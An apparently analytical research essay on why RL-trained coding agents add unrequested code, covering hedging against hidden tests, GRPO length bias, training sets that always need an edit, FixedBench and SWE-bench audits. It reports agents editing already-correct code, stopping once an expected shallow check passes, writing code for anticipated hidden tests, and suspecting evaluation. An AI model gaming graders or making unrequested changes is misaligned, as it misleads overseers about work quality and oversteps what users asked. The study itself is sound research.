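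The grader affects both chances. Tests that check behaviour the request never mentioned would raise *a*. Weak tests of existing behaviour lower *b*, because they miss damage the edit can do. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that SWE-bench's validation leaves out test files that the developers didn't modify for the fix, so a patch can break something those files check and still count as a success. If training tasks have the same gap, hedging raises the expected reward up to a higher pass rate. With *a* still at 0.05 and *b* reduced to 0.005, the break-even pass rate rises to 91%.

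Nobody in this literature has measured *a* and *b* directly, but two of Goel and colleagues' experiments help. One took runs that ended in success and rewound them to the point where the agent's own tests first passed. Of the 3,031 patches graded at that point, 83 (2.7%) failed the hidden task tests, so later editing fixed them. The 2.7% isn't an estimate of *a*, since the later edits may have been ordinary corrections. The experiment can't be used to estimate *b* either, because a sample of successful runs leaves out every patch that further editing broke.

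In the other experiment, the researchers removed every block of code that the visible tests (the agent's own and the project's existing ones) didn't require. Of 2,495 patches that had been successful, 10.9% then failed the hidden tests. So code that no visible test requires sometimes determines whether a patch passes, which gives an agent good reason to write more than it can check. But much of the code that made the difference may have implemented behaviour that the request did ask for and the agent's tests didn't cover, so I expect unrequested code to matter in well under 10.9% of patches.

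### Does hedging fade as agents improve?

If hedging explained the differences between models, those with higher resolve rates should leave less unneeded code. The benchmark correlations described earlier don't fit this well. Resolve rate and code necessity have no clearly positive correlation on SWE-bench Verified and a negative one on DeepSWE.

The DeepSWE result is hard to square with hedging, even after accounting for how hard most of its tasks are. The models resolve between 21% and 68% of the tasks. With the illustrative values of *a* and *b*, hedging would add 0.035 to the weakest model's expected reward and only 0.002 to the strongest's. All the models would therefore gain from hedging, but the weakest should do it most.

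If agents make extra edits to improve their chances of passing, they should make more of them on tasks they are likely to fail. In a regression on the SWE-bench patches, Goel and colleagues found no significant effect of task difficulty on code necessity. Patches for tasks with larger developer fixes did contain a higher share of unneeded code, but that could be because larger fixes leave more places to add code.

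Results on small repairs fit the prediction better, since the models that fix the most functions also tend to make the smallest edits. Zhu and colleagues' prompting experiment suggests a different reason for that pattern. When they added a clause asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, with improvements in 40 of 50 settings.

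If extra edits had been a useful hedge against failure, discouraging them should have lowered pass rates, especially for the models that failed most often. Yet GPT-5.4 with reasoning rose from 72.3% to 81.0%, and GPT-5 with reasoning from 71.3% to 78.5%. A few models did get worse, including DeepSeek R1, which fell from 82.0% to 78.2%. The clause may also have helped by making models read the original code more closely, so these changes don't cleanly measure the harm done by extra edits. Even so, they are the best evidence on the sign of the hedging condition, and they suggest that a reward for passing tests favours restraint on these tasks.

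I wouldn't extend that result to feature requests. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, nearly everything in the function was already correct, so a rewrite could break a lot but fix little. A feature request leaves many more details unspecified, which should raise *a*.

The stronger objection to all these tests is that they should use the agent's pass rate on its training tasks during training. The model learns nothing from groups in which every attempt passes, so developers have a reason to replace easy tasks with harder ones as the agent improves. Its training pass rate might then stay near 50% indefinitely, and hedging might remain worthwhile throughout. Stronger models may also guess better what hidden tests contain, which would give them a higher *a*. If so, the hedging argument could still hold, but it would lose its clearest prediction. For now there is little positive evidence that hedging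 explains why some models add more than others.

### Tests that the grader throws away

Tests that agents write are the largest category of extra edits on SWE-bench. They can't be direct insurance, because the benchmark discards them before grading. In the terms above, *a* and *b* are both zero for including such a test in the patch.

Writing a test may still help the agent get the code right. A test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards shows that the agent has reproduced the bug and fixed it. If attempts that include this step pass more often, training will reinforce test-writing, and the tests will stay in the patch unless the agent deletes them.

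Agents don't seem to use their surviving tests this way very often. Among patches with test edits, Goel and colleagues found that only 8.7% showed a test failing before the fix and passing after it. In 52% of all patches with test edits, the agent wrote every surviving test after its last edit to needed code. That was too late to shape the code, although a passing test could still have led the agent to stop. Across models, resolve rate has a correlation of just +0.07 with a necessity score that counts test edits as unneeded and so mostly reflects how many tests a model writes. Some of this test-writing may help, but it looks more like a convention of good engineering than a method agents depend on to pass. An environment that graded the agent's own tests, however, would reward them directly.

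### Does GRPO itself favour longer output?

A training method can also favour longer attempts for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. The original version of GRPO weights each token by the attempt's advantage divided by the attempt's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this weighting affects successes and failures differently.

If two failed attempts each have an advantage of −1, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000, each token gets a weight of −0.001 in the short attempt and −0.00025 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the long attempt's tokens only a quarter as strongly. Among successful attempts, training reinforces each token more strongly in a short one than in a long one. As a result, the model learns to write shorter successful attempts and longer failed ones.

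Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, response length levelled off, and incorrect answers to the evaluation problems were much shorter than under standard GRPO. The researchers also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older policy-gradient method, and found the same length bias in all of them, although the PPO formula itself doesn't have it.

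Later work mostly supports this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on incorrect responses contributes to the bias, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that the wrong answers from a small Qwen model trained with GRPO were longer than the right ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) traced a related effect to the division by the standard deviation. In its experiments on Countdown, a number puzzle, training on failures alone reproduced the early growth in response length, while training on successes alone did not.

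Several fixes now exist. One method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally however long its attempt is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that drop length normalisation. So we can't safely assume that the bias affects a particular recent coding agent unless its developers say which method they used.

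Even where length bias exists, it acts on the whole response, which for a coding agent includes reasoning and commands as well as edits. If a successful attempt has 20,000 tokens and an unrequested input check adds 100 more, the check lowers the weight on each token by about 0.5%. Among successful attempts, the bias therefore slightly favours the patch without the check. Length bias could plausibly make an agent deliberate for too long on tasks it is failing, but it is a poor explanation for extra code in patches that pass. Response length and edit length are closer in single-prompt repair, where the answer may be little more than the rewritten function.

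The length research is more useful as a demonstration of spillover, in which a model carries extra work over to problems that don't need it. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, tracked simple questions that the model had answered perfectly on its first attempt. Its responses to those questions kept growing as training continued. The researchers call this "length inertia" and interpret it as the model learning that more tokens are a safer route to reward. A coding agent that learned to add extra checks on difficult tasks might also add them to a one-line fix.

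### Maximising, satisficing or habit

Extra edits suggest that an agent is trying to maximise its reward only if they improve its chance of passing and the agent adjusts them to the situation. Such an agent should add more when the request is ambiguous, concentrate on behaviour a test might plausibly check, and stop adding them when it can see the tests. In Zhu and colleagues' small repairs, the extra edits seem to have made success less likely on average, so they are poor evidence of maximising.

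An agent might instead be satisficing, meaning that it works until it is confident enough in the result and then stops. This would explain why unneeded code survives, because the agent has no reason to trim a patch that already seems good enough. Agents often go on editing after their own tests pass, but the source code usually ends up the same. Goel and colleagues found 2,939 patches that had changed since that point and still passed, and only 208 of them ended up with different source code. For code alone, then, agents behave roughly as if they stop once their tests pass. But satisficing doesn't explain why the first version already contains the extra code, when a smaller one would have reached the same threshold sooner.

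Habit explains that more easily. An agent that has learned to add input checks and fallbacks to its functions will add them whether or not they help, at about the same rate on easy tasks as on hard ones. This fits the finding that difficulty has no effect, and also the fairly steady mix of needed and unneeded code in first fixes and revisions. A reward that doesn't depend on the size of an edit would neither strengthen nor weaken such a habit.

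Of the three, habit seems to me the best description of how current agents produce unneeded code, but the reward may still have caused the habit. At a pass rate of 30%, the illustrative hedge is worth 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.02 = +0.029, more than three times its value at 60%. An agent could have picked up the edit early in training, when it failed often and hedging was valuable, and kept it after it stopped raising the expected reward. The resulting behaviour would look the same as a habit copied from pretraining text.

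Researchers could test whether a trained agent adds unneeded code to maximise its reward or out of habit by giving it the same tasks with and without the tests in view, then counting the unneeded blocks. An agent that adds code in case the tests require it should add much less when it can see what they check, while an agent acting from habit should add about as much either way.

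## Does training only on tasks that need a change teach agents always to change something?

A reward for passing tests favors making some edit over making none, even though it may not depend on the size of the fix. The usual training task starts with at least one failing test, so an empty patch always scores zero, however well the agent understood the code.

The idealised training step from the previous section shows how this affects an agent's willingness to leave code alone. Let *q* be the chance that the agent submits an empty patch, and *c* the chance that its patch passes when it does edit. The overall pass rate is then (1 − *q*)*c*. Because an empty patch always has a reward of 0, the step multiplies its probability by 1 − η(1 − *q*)*c*, so

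change in *q* = −η*q*(1 − *q*)*c*

This is never positive. If the agent submits an empty patch 20% of the time and passes half the time when it edits, a step size of 0.1 lowers *q* by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.008. The decline continues on any task the agent sometimes solves, until the agent stops submitting empty patches.

Training on these tasks rewards editing, but only the edit that makes the failing test pass. The mechanism therefore predicts that agents will edit code that is already correct. It predicts that agents will add extra code to a needed fix only if they generalise from "change something" to "change more", and the formula doesn't imply that they will.

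### How training sets choose their tasks

The public training sets all select for tasks that need a change. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) deliberately broke working code in 128 Python projects. They kept a candidate bug only if it made at least one passing test fail, which left about half the candidates, or 50,137 tasks. For one type of candidate, a language model was given only a function's header and description and wrote the body, with no instruction to add a bug. Only 35% of these rewrites broke a test. Yang and colleagues discarded the rest, though some were probably correct and could have been paired with a mistaken bug report to make tasks where the right answer is to change nothing.

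Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, collected 21,336 real tasks for reinforcement learning. They started from about 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project. Each task had to have an issue marked as resolved, a merged pull request that changed both tests and other code, and at least one test that failed before the fix. An issue that maintainers closed as a duplicate or a misunderstanding would normally have no such pull request, so it would not enter the set.

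In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) required the developer patch for each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks to pass more tests than the original code. *SWE-Factory* (2025), *SWE-Hub* (2026) and *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describe similar filters. These six rules all exclude tasks whose correct answer is an empty patch. They are practical because a test that fails before the fix and passes after it is an easy way to confirm that the task has a solution and that the grader can detect one. Companies with closed models may have added other tasks to their private sets, but outsiders can't check.

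The instructions that accompany training tasks can also encourage agents to make unrequested changes. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the agent to edit the source code, handle edge cases, and make its solution general rather than specific to the reported cases. A broader fix follows that prompt, so it is unrequested only if the agent keeps making such fixes for users who never gave those instructions.

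Pan and colleagues provide some direct evidence that training on tasks that need a change makes empty patches rarer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on up to 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the share of runs that ended with no edit fell. But they used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The original models also often got stuck repeating one action, so part of the drop may come from the trained models getting stuck less often before they could edit. And every test task needed a change, so fewer empty patches meant better work, and the result doesn't show how the trained models would treat correct code.

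### What agents do when the bug is already fixed

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested whether finished agents change code when no change is needed. The team, mostly at ETH Zurich, built a benchmark called FixedBench from 200 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they applied the developer patch, so the bug was already fixed, and then gave the agent the original bug report. Agents could edit tests, comments and documentation without penalty, but any change to executable code counted as a failure.

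The agents changed the code in 35 to 65% of cases. The study covered five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, each in its own developer's harness. The conditions were favourable because the agents had a working test environment and could read the project's history, where the latest commit was the fix. When the agents had neither, the share of tasks in which Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's share fell from 60.5% to 52.5%. Adding a test for the fixed bug to the project raised the shares only to 72.7% and 70.0%.

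Gloaguen and colleagues also gave these two models four prompts. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone, with margins of error of 4 to 7 percentage points.

| Prompt | What it adds to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | A request to edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Instructions to reproduce the bug, then fix it and check the fix | 65.5% | 47.5% |
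| Abstain or fix | Instructions to reproduce the bug, change nothing if it is absent, and otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Giving the agent permission to change nothing helped, and it didn't noticeably reduce either model's success on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the bug hadn't been fixed. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect.

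GPT-5.4 mini can evidently leave code alone, since adding the "abstain or fix" instructions to the plain bug report raises its score from 60.5% to 88.5% with no further training. The model seems to read a bug report as a request for a patch by default. Training in which every report was true and every success contained an edit could produce that default. So could exposure to ordinary language, because people who send a bug report usually do want a fix. Gloaguen and colleagues also compare the behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human preferences to go along with a user's beliefs. On that account, the agent accepts the report's premise, and preference training may be as responsible as rewards based on tests.

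Their analysis of Sonnet 4.6's runs suggests that most of the unnecessary edits came from not noticing that the bug was gone. GPT-5.4 labelled the agent's actions in each run. The agent acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in 90.8% of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 25.7% of those where it made edits. So in about 18 of the 200 runs, the agent acknowledged the fix and edited anyway, while in about 52 it edited without acknowledging the fix. This split is approximate because the labels matched human labels with 80.5% precision and 75.0% recall. In 87.1% of the runs with edits, the agent fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one, which nobody had asked it to do.

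Training could still explain why agents fail to notice that a reported bug doesn't exist. In the public sets, the reported bug always exists, so checking the report can help an agent find the bug, but the agent is never rewarded for concluding that there is nothing to do. An agent trained this way may have learned to trust bug reports more than it learned to edit whether or not a change is needed.

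*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer or comparable models in a similar condition. When the reported bug was absent, only 10.7% of runs both returned an empty patch and said that the bug wasn't there. Requiring both is much stricter than FixedBench's rule, under which Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69.2% of the runs that counted as leaving the code alone. Some runs also failed because they used up their steps, including more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

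GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the eight models at ordinary repairs, never met the rule, while the weakest, Qwen3-Coder 30B, met it in 30.4% of runs. Across all eight, the rank correlation between success at ordinary repairs and correct handling of absent bugs is about −0.8. I would expect this if training on repairs also made models less likely to leave code unchanged, but I wouldn't put much weight on it with only eight models and so strict a rule.

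Gloaguen and colleagues write that the behaviour "likely stems from the reinforcement learning post-training procedure", which they say consists mostly of tasks that require a change, citing SWE-rebench among other work. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't do any training runs to test it. All five models were already trained, and the researchers didn't compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or train a model on a different mix of tasks.

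### Agents also leave wrong fixes alone

A simple habit of always editing doesn't easily explain another result from the same study. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks and applied a wrong or incomplete fix written by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. They solved only 8.7% and 5.3% of the tasks, compared with 27.3% and 24.4% on the same tasks without the bad patch.

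Both models left wrong fixes alone at least as often as correct ones. The tasks with wrong fixes are clearly harder, so the small difference for Sonnet 4.6 may not be meaningful. But an agent with a general compulsion to edit should have edited most of these projects. The models appear to respond to signs that someone has already attempted a fix, without reliably judging whether the fix works.

The problem therefore looks more like poor checking, with errors in both directions, than too much action. The "abstain or fix" prompt, which helped most on correct code, also raised the share of wrong fixes left untouched, to 81.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. It made both models stop more often without helping them judge when to stop, which supports this reading.

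A weaker version of the training explanation could still be true. Standard training tasks start from a project with an unfixed bug, so they give an agent practice at fixing bugs but little at evaluating someone else's fix. An agent trained this way could have a strong tendency to patch when it sees no fix, but behave inconsistently when it sees one. The inconsistency would come from a lack of practice, not from a learned rule that every task needs an edit.

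### Why adding finished code might not be enough

Adding tasks where the code is already correct would do little to discourage unnecessary changes if the reward depends only on passing tests. An empty patch passes on such a task, but so does any edit that breaks nothing, so many groups of attempts would contain no failures to learn from.

Suppose a share *f* of the training tasks need no change and the agent can't tell which ones. As before, *c* is its chance of success when it edits code that needs a fix, and *b* is now the chance that an edit breaks correct code. The two blanket policies earn, on average,

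always edit: (1 − *f*)*c* + *f*(1 − *b*)

never edit: *f*

Always editing earns more than never editing as long as (1 − *f*)*c* is greater than *fb*. With *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.02, that holds until about 96% of the tasks need no change. If the grader instead gives zero for any code edit on a task that needs none, as FixedBench does, always editing earns only (1 − *f*)*c*. With the same *c*, it is then better only until one third of the tasks need no change.

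An agent that checks the code first and acts on what it finds could beat both blanket policies, and a training set that also contained wrong fixes would penalise the agent for stopping too readily. To test Gloaguen and colleagues' hypothesis fairly, researchers could train two copies of one model, one with these extra tasks and the stricter grading and one without, and run both on FixedBench. If the extra tasks made no difference, a lack of practice at leaving code alone would be a poor explanation for unnecessary changes.

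### Extra steps are not extra code

Agents also keep working after they have solved a task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step of a run and later graded each version with the benchmark's hidden tests. If the patch first passes at step *F* and the agent stops at step *S*, the lag is *S* − *F*, and the share of the run that comes after the first correct patch is (*S* − *F*) ÷ *S*.

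In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the median share of the run that came after the agent had a correct patch was 35% for Qwen3-Coder, 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for Laguna-XS.2, an open model.

Very little of this work changes the source code. Verification, such as running tests and writing check scripts, made up 48 to 63% of the later steps, and exploring the project made up another 15 to 29%. Further source edits made up only 2 to 6%, except for Seed-OSS on a harder benchmark, where they made up 19%. Qwen3-Coder's median lag on SWE-bench Verified was 16 steps, 2% of which were source edits, so it made about one source edit every three runs. Goel and colleagues found that agents write almost none of the unneeded code during debugging steps.

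The extra checking is also partly justified, because the agent can't see the hidden tests and so doesn't know whether it has finished. Among runs that reached a correct patch at some point, the first source edit was already correct in 38 to 82% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. An agent that always stopped after its first edit would therefore submit many wrong patches. However, 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and ended in failure. A reward for passing tests doesn't penalize extra steps, so it can reinforce checking when checking catches enough mistakes, without giving the agent a reason to put more code in the patch.

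Chen and colleagues studied persistence where it clearly doesn't help by adding obstacles to solvable repair tasks that the agent could not properly remove itself, such as read-only source files. They call it an "evidence-action gap" when an agent's own tool results show what is still possible but its effort and next actions don't follow from them. In 98.6% of the runs with a lasting obstacle, the agent collected enough evidence to know that it needed outside help, on average within the first eight steps. It then made an average of about 39 more tool calls, and about a third of runs continued to the 80-step limit.

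They attribute this to "a side effect of training for completion". Again, no training run tests the claim, and a simple version of it doesn't easily explain the differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in 90.4% of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87.1%, but the two GPT-5.6 models never did and the two Qwen3-Coder models almost never did, although developers presumably trained all of these coding models to complete tasks. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. As with FixedBench, much of the behaviour changed once the agent had an explicit alternative to finishing the job.

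### Agents that stop too early

Some agents have the opposite problem and do too little. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes training and evaluating large agents that reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests, and stopped as soon as those passed. They left edge cases and sometimes the real requirement unfinished. Fu distinguishes this from cheating because the agents did just enough to satisfy the check they expected, without tampering with the tests or exploiting a fault in the grader.

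This is one practitioner's undated account, with no counts of how often it happened. Fu says that the cause is still unclear and that the problem tends to get worse as models grow. The reports of stopping early and of persisting too long could both be right, because a reward for passing tests could produce either behavior. An agent has a reason to keep checking if it expects thorough hidden tests, and a reason to stop if it expects a shallow check. So we can't use "training for completion" to predict which behavior a given agent will show unless we also know what it expects the grader to check.

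Those expectations may affect FixedBench too. Fu cites a case from an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in which an agent couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because its copy of the project already contained the fix. The agent concluded it was probably in an evaluation and went looking for the existing fix. FixedBench uses well-known public tasks that normally require a patch. A model that recognises one of them might edit correct code because it expects to be graded on a patch, even if it would leave the same code alone in a private project. Repeating the experiment with unpublished bug reports would show how much of the 35 to 65% comes from that expectation.

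## Do the tests give credit for more than the request asked?

A reward directly gives credit for unrequested work if the task's tests check something that the request left out. This can easily happen because the request and the tests usually come from different people. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with tests. The agent receives the issue, which describes a problem. The tests come from the pull request that solved it, and the developer could have fixed a neighbouring bug at the same time and tested that too.

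A wide test checks behaviour that the user didn't mention in the request. On a task with a wide test, a patch that does exactly what the user asked can earn zero because it lacks the extra behaviour needed for the full reward.

### One issue in the request, three in the tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user reported that it misses the solution 0 whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` leaves out 0, even though 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17.

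The developer's pull request fixed the missing zero and closed two other issues about the same function. According to its summary, `nthroot_mod` now supports composite moduli (values of *p* that aren't prime). The tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only the report about the missing zero. OpenAI says models often fix the reported problem correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

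Suppose a model makes eight attempts at this task during group-relative training. Seven only add the missing zero, and one also rewrites the function and happens to satisfy the remaining tests. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the patch with the rewrite has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Training reinforces the patch that went beyond the request and discourages the seven that did only what was asked. If all eight had only added the missing zero, every reward would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

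Most extra code, such as a type check or a logging line, wouldn't have helped here because it doesn't make a function handle composite moduli. The test therefore rewards one particular unrequested behaviour rather than extra work in general. But accepting more inputs than the user mentioned is close to the broad generalisation that models so often add to small repairs. An agent with that habit might occasionally pass a test like this without having guessed what it checks.

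Wide tests also affect measurements of the excess. If a patch includes code to support composite moduli, removing that code makes a test fail, so the method Goel and colleagues use would count it as needed. That code was needed to earn the reward, but the user never asked for it. Their count of unneeded blocks is an upper bound on the excess only where the tests match the request.

OpenAI also published a case in which GPT-5.2 mentioned hidden tests in its reasoning while considering whether to add a parameter. The task comes from Django, a web framework, and its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that was not explicitly requested. GPT-5.2 recalled that a version of Django from around that time had this parameter, and its reasoning continued: "We will implement now. Hidden tests will check new behavior." This looks like unrequested code written for the grader. However, GPT-5.2 knew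 what to add because its training data included information about Django's later releases, so the case is weak evidence about agents that add input checks without knowing what the tests contain.

### How common are wide tests?

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researchers gave the counts for the two largest categories. The other numbers in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

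| Audit finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | Matching a detail of the developers' own solution |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | Adding a specific behaviour that the request left out |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | Varies |
| No material fault found | 56 | 40.6% | Doing what the request asked |

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Wide and narrow tests both cause failures, so they should be far more common in the audited tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. If none of the other 362 tasks has a wide test, the rate for SWE-bench Verified is 26 in 500, or 5.2%.

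The true rate could be higher, because the selection misses some wide tests that are very relevant here. If o3 habitually added the behaviour a wide test checks, it would pass every time and the task would never reach the auditors. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI said in the interview that reviewers find faults much more easily when they can compare a task with a strong agent's best attempt than when they read the task alone. Wide tests that agents routinely pass would therefore be hard to notice.

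OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

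The second audit calls wide tests "underspecified prompts" and narrow tests "overly strict tests". It adds categories for tests that check too little and for prompts that point to the wrong behaviour. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* reports that overly strict tests were the most common fault. Faros sells a competing way to evaluate coding agents, but its description is consistent with the earlier audit, where narrow tests outnumbered wide ones by almost two to one.

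Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro has reached 80.3%, but by the engineers' count only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14.4% of the tasks are broken and were still solved. Some of these may have been easier to pass because their tests check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves at least 5% of tasks where a model passed despite a fault that should make the tests reject some valid solutions. The same calculation with the agent-assisted review gives 3.6%. The model could have passed these tasks by guessing a detail, remembering the real fix or doing more than the prompt asked, and we can't tell which from these totals.

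SWE-bench Pro also changes what counts as unrequested. Its builders added a requirements section to the prompts, describing details of the developers' implementation so that agents would have less to guess. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an audit of 100 random tasks, says that these sections often list details that no test checks. An agent that implements those details is following the prompt, even though the tests don't need the code.

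The same post found that the most common fault in the tests was that they were too lenient. One request was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. This conflicts with OpenAI's results, in which tests that check too little were the main fault in only 4.1% to 9.4% of tasks. The post relied heavily on Claude's reading of each task, so OpenAI's figures are probably more reliable.

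### When would guessing at wide tests pay?

Even if wide tests are uncommon, adding extra code to every patch could pay if it satisfied them often enough. Let *w* be the share of training tasks with a wide test, and *p* the chance that the agent gets the requested part right on any task. On a task with a wide test, assume that a patch without extra code always fails, and let *g* be the chance that the extra code supplies the missing behaviour. On every other task, let *b* be the chance that the extra code breaks a patch that would have passed. Adding extra code to every patch then changes the pass rate by

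net gain = *wpg* − (1 − *w*)*pb* = *p*[*wg* − (1 − *w*)*b*]

and it pays only if *g* ÷ *b* is greater than (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*.

With *w* at 5.2%, *g* has to be more than 18 times *b*. If extra code breaks 2% of good patches, it must supply the unmentioned behaviour on more than 36% of the tasks with wide tests. A routine input check seems very unlikely to do that. If weak tests of existing behaviour let most damage through and *b* is only 0.5%, the threshold falls to about 9%, which an agent that knows what developers tend to fix together might reach. In a training set as faulty as the 138 audited tasks, where *w* is 18.8%, the thresholds for the same two values of *b* would be about 9% and 2%. These values of *b* are only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that wide tests create a general incentive to do more only if the training tasks are unusually bad or the agent's guesses are unusually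 good.

The chance of getting the requested part right, *p*, multiplies the whole expression, so it affects the size of the gain but not its sign. If guessing helps at all, it helps a stronger agent more. Ordinary hedging loses value as an agent improves, but with wide tests even an agent that always fulfils the request fails without the extra behaviour. On DeepSWE, the models that solve more tasks tend to leave more unneeded code, which fits guessing at wide tests better than it fits ordinary hedging. But nobody has published a count of wide tests in DeepSWE or in those models' training data.

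### Tests that penalise broad edits

Tests of existing behaviour discourage broad edits, but how strongly depends on which tests the grader runs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* added the test files that SWE-bench skips and found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed. Some of those patches may have failed because of a bad fix rather than extra edits, but either way SWE-bench had not penalized them.

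Narrow tests are more common than wide ones and usually give no credit for doing more. OpenAI's example comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The request was for one of pylint's tools to use Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although that name isn't in the request. A correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error, even if it also adds input checks or handles more cases. An agent can pass only by guessing or remembering the name.

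Training on narrow tests could therefore teach an agent to imitate the developers' likely design. Such training probably favours patches that follow the project's conventions, and an agent that restructures working code has more chances to remove something the tests depend on.

Faros AI has figures on both effects. Its researchers used a language model to score several hundred patches for about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks against a checklist for each task. They then examined 152 patches that had failed the tests but scored better than the average passing patch. Of these, 23% were valid solutions whose design differed from the developers', and 7% passed every test for the requested change but broke an existing test. This sample leaves out most failures, and Faros says its scoring was wrong in about a fifth of the cases. Still, patches in the sample lost the reward for an unexpected design about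 three times as often as for breaking existing behaviour.

### Extra behaviour that the tests miss

Tests may also not check what a patch adds, in which case the extra behaviour doesn't affect the score. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* used a tool called PatchDiff to measure how often this happens. PatchDiff compares the agent's patch with the developers' patch. It finds functions that either patch affects and that the developers' tests call directly, then shows a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. Such a test proves that the patches behave differently, but not which one is right.

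PatchDiff found such differences in 29.6% of the passing patches from three repair agents. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. In 46.8% of them, the agent's solution was similar to the developers' but gave slightly different results, and in 27.3% the agent changed more behaviour than the developers did. Multiplying 29.6% by 27.3% suggests that about 8% of all passing patches visibly changed more behaviour than the developer patch. The sample is small, the agents are old, and the developer patch is again the standard for what was wanted.

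One of the study's examples shows that unrequested behaviour can also come from disabling an existing check. When a setting called `evaluate` was off, SymPy wrongly rejected some valid points as having imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever `evaluate` was off, which stopped the false errors but also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates. Both patches passed the benchmark's tests, and only the additional test from PatchDiff exposed the difference.

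Human reviewers also reject many passing patches. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who had written each patch. METR estimates that the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR adjusted this estimate for inconsistent reviewing, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of developer patches that the projects had merged.

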